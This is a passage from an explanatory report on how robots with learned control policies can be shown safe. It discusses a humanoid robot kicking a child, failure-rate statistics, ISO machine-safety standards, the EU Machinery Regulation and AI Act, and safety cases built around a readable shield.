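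Storing the example arm's 30 inputs and six targets five times a second takes about 62 megabytes a day. A robot that uses three small camera images at the same rate produces roughly 8 gigabytes an hour, so its recorder might overwrite old data and save the last few hours whenever there is a contact, an alarm or an emergency stop. Regardless of the legal requirements, operators should keep data long enough that it is still available if someone reports an injury the next morning.

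### The kick in Xinjiang

*The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026), published in The Asia Business Daily in June 2026, describes an accident at an amusement park in Xinjiang, in north-western China. A humanoid robot was giving a martial arts show when a kindergarten boy leaned in close, and its foot hit him in the abdomen during a spinning kick. He was reportedly not seriously injured. Chinese media identified the robot as a Unitree G1. A video of the kick spread widely (Zwiezen, 2026, *Robot Kicks Small Child In Stomach During Event*).

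The cause is much less clear. Lim writes that such shows use programmed moves and that robots like the G1 are still poor at recognising and avoiding sudden changes around them. The robot may plausibly have carried out its routine without reacting to the boy, but this isn't the finding of an investigation. Lim does not establish whether any function for detecting people was switched on, whether an operator could have stopped the robot, or how far away the audience was supposed to stand. It is also unclear whether a learned policy was controlling the legs, so the accident is not evidence that opacity injured anyone.

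Prada (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". If so, the kick counted as a success at the task, and a detector like FIPER might well not have raised an alarm. FIPER requires both an unfamiliar scene and uncertainty about the next movement. The child made the scene unfamiliar, but a fixed routine leaves no such uncertainty. A simple distance rule could have stopped the routine if the robot had measured the distance and been able to stop mid-kick.

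A recorder could show whether the boy appeared in the sensor data, which program commanded the leg, and whether anyone pressed a stop button. Lim mentions that a G1 had already injured a child in March, when it swung its arm during a dance in Shanxi Province. With recordings of both accidents, an investigator could check whether they had the same cause.

### Replaying an accident

If an opaque policy did command the movement, the investigator can feed the recorded inputs to the same version of the network and confirm that it produces the same action. This rules out some explanations, such as a faulty motor or a tampered log, but doesn't explain why the network produced the action. A recording of the network's internal activity doesn't explain this either, because, as Jin and colleagues point out, a feature that becomes active at the same time as an event need not have caused it.

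To look for the reason for a failure, the investigator has to change something and run the network again. Suppose a robot arm that avoids moving objects has struck a person who was sitting still. If the investigator edits the recorded images so that the person's hands move slightly, and the network now chooses a detour, that is good evidence that it was responding to motion. This test works for a single decision but not for several seconds of movement, because a different movement by the arm would have changed what the person did next, and the recording contains only what the person actually did.

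## Testing, standards and the case put to an assessor

Replaying an accident helps only after it has happened, but whoever approves a robot needs evidence beforehand. The obvious way to get that evidence is to run the robot for a long time and count what goes wrong.

### How many quiet hours are enough

Suppose a robot causes dangerous events independently of each other, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability that $n$ hours pass without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after $n$ quiet hours, an engineer asks which rate would have given such luck only a 5 percent chance:

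$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a robot runs for $n$ hours without a dangerous event, an engineer can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below $3/n$ per hour, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no events would be less than about 5 percent. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that a robot causes fewer than one dangerous event per million hours therefore takes three million hours without one. That is 342 years of continuous operation for one robot, or about three and a half years for a hundred. If one event occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

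Even if Agility's 65,000 hours of operation with Digit contained no dangerous event, that would show only that the rate of such events is below about one in 22,000 hours for robots behind barriers. Only hours in which something could have gone wrong count as evidence, so if people are near a robot for a tenth of its working time, three million hours of work contain 300,000 hours of exposure. Somebody also has to notice the events, and a fitter who pulls a hand away in time may never report the near miss.

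Retraining sets the count back to zero, because new weights make a new policy. A fleet of 100 robots that gets an update every month collects 73,000 hours per version, so testing in use can never push its rate below one in 24,000 hours. Engineers could carry over the old hours if they could show that the update left the relevant behaviour alone, but for a network nobody can read, that is hard to show. (A shield that stays the same keeps its own count.)

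Test hours accumulate much faster in simulation than in real trials. The example arm's simulator runs five times faster than real time, so a thousand copies would get through three million hours in 25 days. The tests would establish a limit on the accident rate in the simulator, where the person replays one recorded scene with small shifts. Real trials are still needed to show how closely this rate matches the real one, and simulation does not make those trials faster.

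A change of surroundings can weaken a result even if nothing about the robot changes. The overall rate is an average over situations,

$$\lambda = \sum_i p_i \lambda_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of hours spent in situation $i$. If someone sits at the bench in 1 percent of the test hours, three million quiet hours include 30,000 with a seated person. For those hours alone, the rule of three gives a limit of one event in 10,000 hours. Once the operator moves the arm to a workshop where everyone sits, this is the limit that applies, and it is a hundred times weaker.

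### Looking for failures on purpose

Waiting for rare events wastes most of the test time, so engineers also search for them. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish verification, which proves that a system has a property, from falsification, which searches for an input that violates the property. Falsification is good at finding faults, but a search that finds none doesn't prove that the system has none.

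A search works better if it can tell a near miss from a comfortable pass. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, provides a score for this. If the arm must stay at least 10 centimetres from a person's wrists, the score of a run is

$$\rho = \min_t \big[\,d(t) - 0.1\,\big],$$

where $d(t)$ is the distance in metres at time $t$. A random scene might score 0.40. The program makes the person arrive half a second later, the score drops to 0.15, and the program keeps that change and tries another. If it reaches −0.02, the arm has come within 8 centimetres and the engineer has a failure to repair.

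To get a failure rate from these tests, the engineer has to weight each kind of scene by how often it really occurs, because the program searched for bad scenes. Suppose the arm fails in 20 of 500 tests with a seated person, and such scenes make up 1 in 10,000 work cycles. They contribute 0.04 × 0.0001, or four failures per million cycles. Somebody has to observe the workshop to learn the 1 in 10,000, since the tests only provide the 4 percent.

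An assessor told that a search found no faults should ask how good the search was. One way to measure this is to plant known faults in the policy and count how many the search finds. Scenes that engineers used to repair the policy can't count as tests afterwards, because they adjusted the new version to handle those scenes.

Searching for failures can justify rejecting a robot within an afternoon. To justify accepting one, testers can count failures over many trials, but this takes too long to confirm the low failure rates required for machine safety.

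### What a performance level measures

Machine-safety engineers establish such low rates by calculation. The standard ISO 13849 grades a safety function by how often it may fail dangerously. The last column below shows how long a test would have to run to establish the same rate by the rule of three.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Failure-free test hours needed |
|---|---|---|
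| a | 10 to 100 | 30,000 |
| b | 3 to 10 | 300,000 |
| c | 1 to 3 | 1 million |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 3 million |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 30 million |

The calculation starts from parts that manufacturers have tested in bulk. Suppose 10 percent of a certain type of switch have failed dangerously after 2 million operations, and a machine operates the switch ten times an hour. The standard's formula for the mean time to a dangerous failure gives

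$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{0.1 \cdot 10} = 2{,}000{,}000 \text{ hours},$$

or 0.5 dangerous failures per million hours. A second switch in series can still cut the power if the first one sticks. If the controller checks both on every cycle, the main remaining danger is a cause that disables both at once, such as overheating. Ding and colleagues, the Siemens researchers who studied a humanoid cell, cautiously assume in one of their calculations that a tenth of failures are of this kind. That would leave the pair with one dangerous failure in about 20 million hours.

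A grade under ISO 13849 requires more than a low failure rate. It also depends on the structure of the function, the share of dangerous faults that the system detects by itself (at least 99 percent in the Siemens reference design), and protection against common-cause failures, for which designers must collect at least 65 points from a list of measures. The calculated failure rate is still an estimate, and a parallel standard, IEC 62061, gives a total about 70 percent higher for the same design.

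ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, determines which functions need such a grade. By default, its 2011 edition required level d and a structure in which no single fault disables the function. The 2025 edition sets requirements for each function separately and includes the rules on contact with people from the earlier ISO/TS 15066. If an arm relies on speed and separation monitoring, the graded function covers everything from measuring the person's distance to applying the brakes. If it relies on power and force limiting, the function must keep force, pressure or energy below the limit for each body part.

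Following these standards is not always enough. The final draft of the 2025 edition estimates a robot's effective mass in a collision as half its total mass. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments showing that this estimate is wrong and that the calculation should use the reflected mass.

### Why designers leave the policy out

None of this arithmetic works for a learned policy. Switches wear out at rates that engineers can measure on other switches of the same type, but a network doesn't wear out. If it outputs a dangerous action for a certain combination of inputs, it does so every time, and its failure rate depends on how often that combination occurs.

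Running two copies of a policy doesn't help either, because both make the same mistake at the same moment. The second switch was supposed to guard against this kind of common-cause failure. Separately trained policies may also share the mistake if they learned from the same scenes.

For ordinary software, ISO 13849 relies on the development process. Developers write down what the program must do, review the code against that description and test each part. A reviewer can check whether a line of code matches the description, but nobody can write such a description for one of the example arm's 11,084 numbers.

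Designers therefore include the shield, its sensors and the brakes in the safety function, but not the policy. Developers can then retrain the policy every week without reopening the assessment, as long as the new version still cannot bypass the shield.

If the shield relies on cameras, however, the learned person detector is inside the boundary, and every objection to grading the policy also applies to grading the detector.

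### Standards and law in December 2026

No published ISO standard yet covers a humanoid that walks among factory workers. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), an automated summary of a guide prepared for Robot Magazine, reported in September that none of five relevant ISO texts had appeared. The closest fit, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots that must balance actively, and it had no publication date. A new edition of ISO 13482, for service robots, was in final approval. Which standard applies depends on the job, so the same humanoid can fall under different standards on a production line and in a shop. Sárosi also found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

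China has announced a much larger programme. A draft from its industry ministry proposes at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). They would cover areas including test methods, grades of capability, unique identifiers and safety governance. The public could comment until 23 September. A government initiative from June aims for the capacity to deploy humanoids by the ten thousand by the end of 2026, before the target date for the standards.

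In Europe the law is ahead of the standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Products that reached the market lawfully before that date may stay on sale. The Regulation has special rules for machines "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy:

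- The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space.
- Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and someone must keep the data for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times.
- Where relevant, the machine must tell its operators comprehensibly "what it is going to do and why".

For control systems in general, it also requires a log of interventions and safety software versions, which must remain available for five years after each upload. Neither the machine nor its operator may change the limits of a safety function where this could create a hazard, and the ban expressly covers changes during a learning phase. A hand-written shield with fixed limits can easily meet this requirement.

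The rules on modifications fit learned policies less well. Someone who substantially modifies a machine must have its conformity assessed again, but under the Regulation, a modification is substantial only if the manufacturer had not foreseen or planned it and it requires certain new protective measures. A monthly retraining that the manufacturer planned from the start falls outside this definition, even though the test hours accumulated before it no longer count. The manufacturer must still consider foreseeable changes to the machine in the original risk assessment, and an assessor should ask how that assessment could cover weights that did not exist yet.

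Robots were also due to come under the EU's AI Act. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also removed machinery from most of the Act. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's rules, including those on risk management, data quality, human oversight, logs and the reporting of serious incidents. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, the Machinery Regulation will apply without them to robots with learned policies for about a year and a half.

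### Whether a frozen policy counts as self-evolving

Most robot policies stop learning before they leave the factory. Whether such a policy counts as "self-evolving" matters because the Regulation's strictest list includes machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour that ensure safety functions. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that an outside body must assess products on that list.

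The Regulation doesn't define the term, and its recitals, which explain the law's purpose but aren't binding, support conflicting readings. In the text that Parliament adopted, published in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), recital 55 exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network meets the first condition but doesn't obviously meet the second, since nobody programmed its behaviour. Recital 54 justifies outside assessment by such systems' dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. A network with frozen weights is still opaque and dependent on data.

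The testing company Intertek (2025) interprets the Regulation broadly, saying that a system that learned only before deployment can still count as self-evolving if it was designed to adapt its behaviour based on that learning. Intertek has an interest in a broad reading because it sells assessments. The phrase "adapt its behaviour" is also hardly clearer than "self-evolving".

The Commission's official guide may settle the matter, although it will not be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, updated on 11 November 2026, reports that national experts had endorsed four chapters, but the draft on AI-based safety functions still lacked full approval.

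There is no authoritative answer yet. The narrow reading fits the word "evolving" better, while the broad one fits the reasons for the rule. A manufacturer can often avoid the problem because the strict list applies only to systems that ensure a safety function. The example arm's policy doesn't, so it is not covered on either reading. A learned person detector that feeds the shield does ensure a safety function, and it would be prudent to have an outside body assess it even if it is frozen.

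### A safety case for the example arm

A safety case for the example arm could start from the claim that, within stated limits, the moving arm will touch a person less than once in a million hours.

The claim includes the limits within which it holds. The arm is bolted to one bench and carries only foam blocks. Only adults who work there may come near it, and their hands move at no more than 2 metres per second. The arm uses one approved gripper, and its joints never exceed 2 radians per second. A person may still bump into the arm when it is at rest.

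| Step in the argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The limits exclude hazards that the shield can't measure | Risk assessment; a gripper that holds only foam blocks | Hazards that nobody listed |
| The tracking system locates every body part within a stated error and delay | Comparison with independent measurements, including seated and half-hidden people | Postures or clothing unlike those in the trials |
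| Every approved movement can end in a stop before a person reaches the arm | The shield's proof; braking times measured at full speed and load | Faster hands; worn brakes |
| The policy has no way around the shield | Review of wiring and code; trials with a program that aims the arm at a dummy | Faults that affect both computers |
| The electronics carry out the check and the stop | Failure rates of the parts; deliberately caused faults | Errors in the rates or the software |
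| The limits still hold a year later | Locked settings, a version log, regular brake tests | Changes that nobody reports |

None of these steps depends on why the policy chooses a movement. In the fourth step, the engineers replace the policy with the worst one they can think of, so the result also applies to any later version that uses the same interface.

The case is incomplete because Thumm and Althoff ran their shield in simulation on an ordinary laptop, which has no certified failure rate. A manufacturer would have to move the shield to a fail-safe controller. The one in the Siemens cell needs 15 to 40 milliseconds per cycle for a much simpler task, whereas the shield runs every 4 milliseconds. If the shield ran only every 40 milliseconds, a hand could move 8 centimetres between checks, so the arm would have to stay farther from people.

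The second step is the weakest. The failure rates of the steps add up, so if the electronics fail dangerously once in ten million hours but the tracking system misses a person once in 10,000 hours, the whole chain fails about once in 10,000 hours. Engineers would again need three million hours of testing to show that a learned detector misses someone less than once in a million hours. The practical solution is to use a certified laser scanner or light curtain. These devices give less information about where someone's hands are, so the arm has to stop earlier and gets less done, but the manufacturer can state a failure rate for the step.

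### The same case for a humanoid

For the Unitree G1 in the Siemens cell, the claim would be that the robot hits or falls on a person in the cell less than once in a million hours. The claim would apply only within limits that include a fixed route, a restricted walking speed and a one-inch cube as the only load.

| Step in the argument | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The light curtain detects anyone who enters | Engineers can calculate a failure rate |
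| The fail-safe controller orders a stop | Engineers can calculate a failure rate |
| The robot receives the order | Uncertified, because the receiving program runs on an ordinary computer; losing the signal also triggers a stop |
| The robot stops and stays upright while someone is near | **The case fails here:** there is no failure rate, only twelve successful stops |
| The limits still hold a year later | As for the arm, plus a check of every change to the balance controller |

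At this step, the arm's safety case relies on brakes, while the balancing robot's relies on its balance controller. The Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. Balancing during a protective stop fits that definition, so a designer can't exclude this controller from the safety functions as they can the arm's policy.

Engineers could try to supply the missing figure by testing, but the number of stops they need depends on how often people enter. If someone interrupts the curtain once an hour, no more than one stop in a million may end in a fall. Showing this takes three million successful stops by the rule of three, or almost six years of testing at one stop a minute, day and night. If a locked gate keeps people out except for one visit a month, about one stop in 1,400 may fail. Showing that takes about 4,100 successful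 stops, which a test rig could complete in three days.

Limiting how often the stop is needed is also one of the interim measures Ding and colleagues suggest. They add that the robot should walk only at speeds from which it can recover, and that designers should treat a balance controller fault as a fall and provide physical protection against it. The short trial would still have to cover the worst moments of the stride and the worst floor, and it would leave out falls that happen later, while the visitor is standing next to the robot. The case becomes sound if the robot must sit down and switch off before the gate unlocks, but it is then a case for keeping people away from a working humanoid.

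The European rules also assume a different kind of machine. After a normal stop, a machine must cut the energy to its actuators. If it needs to keep the energy on for operational reasons, as a standing humanoid would, it must monitor and maintain the stop. An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and for a robot in mid-stride the two demands conflict. If the state of the art puts some objectives out of reach, the Regulation requires the manufacturer to come as close as possible. An assessor may have to decide whether the manufacturer has come close enough, with no published standard to consult.

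### Does the assessor need to know why?

The arm's safety case contains no explanation of how the policy works internally. Experts disagree about whether a safety case needs one, and the best-known argument that it doesn't comes from medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories about mechanisms have often turned out to be wrong. London therefore argues that careful trials showing a system to be accurate and reliable can justify its use even if nobody can explain its decisions.

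Critics answer that a record of reliability covers only the conditions in which it was compiled. London accepts part of this, and would restrict systems to the tasks for which they have been validated. But the boundaries of a task are unclear. In CoinRun, agents trained with the coin at the end of the level often ignored it when researchers moved it elsewhere, even though the game was otherwise the same.

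The comparison with drugs also fails because robot safety is much harder to confirm by testing. A trial with a few thousand patients can show that a drug relieves pain and can rule out a serious side effect that affects one patient in a thousand. Machine safety requires failure rates so low that confirming them would take centuries of robot time. Aspirin also stays the same from year to year, whereas a manufacturer may replace a robot's policy every month. London's argument supports trusting an opaque policy to pack boxes efficiently, because anyone can count the boxes, but it gives much less support to trusting the policy not to blind somebody.

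The example arm's safety case gets around this because people understand the shield, so the case doesn't have to explain the policy or rest on reliability alone. The shield is the part that prevents the injury, so it meets Rudin's demand for readable models where that demand matters most. The humanoid has no such part yet, so an assessor needs either an explanation of its balance controller or evidence from a very large number of stops.

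The critics also reply that people hurt by a robot are owed an explanation. If an arm breaks a fitter's finger, telling them that this happens less than once in a million hours doesn't explain why it happened to them, because the figure describes all the arms together. Defenders of London's view can say that a patient harmed by a well-tested drug is in the same position. But that patient usually agreed to take the drug and expected to benefit from it, while the fitter may simply have been assigned to work near the arm.

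Answering the fitter's question may not require an account of the network either. If the shield's log shows that the tracking system placed the hand 30 centimetres from where it was, the fitter can learn that and ask who approved the system and what they knew about its errors. People can give and defend reasons in reply. But the fitter may not get to see the log. The Machinery Regulation requires the one-year record "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, and that provision gives an injured person no right to it.
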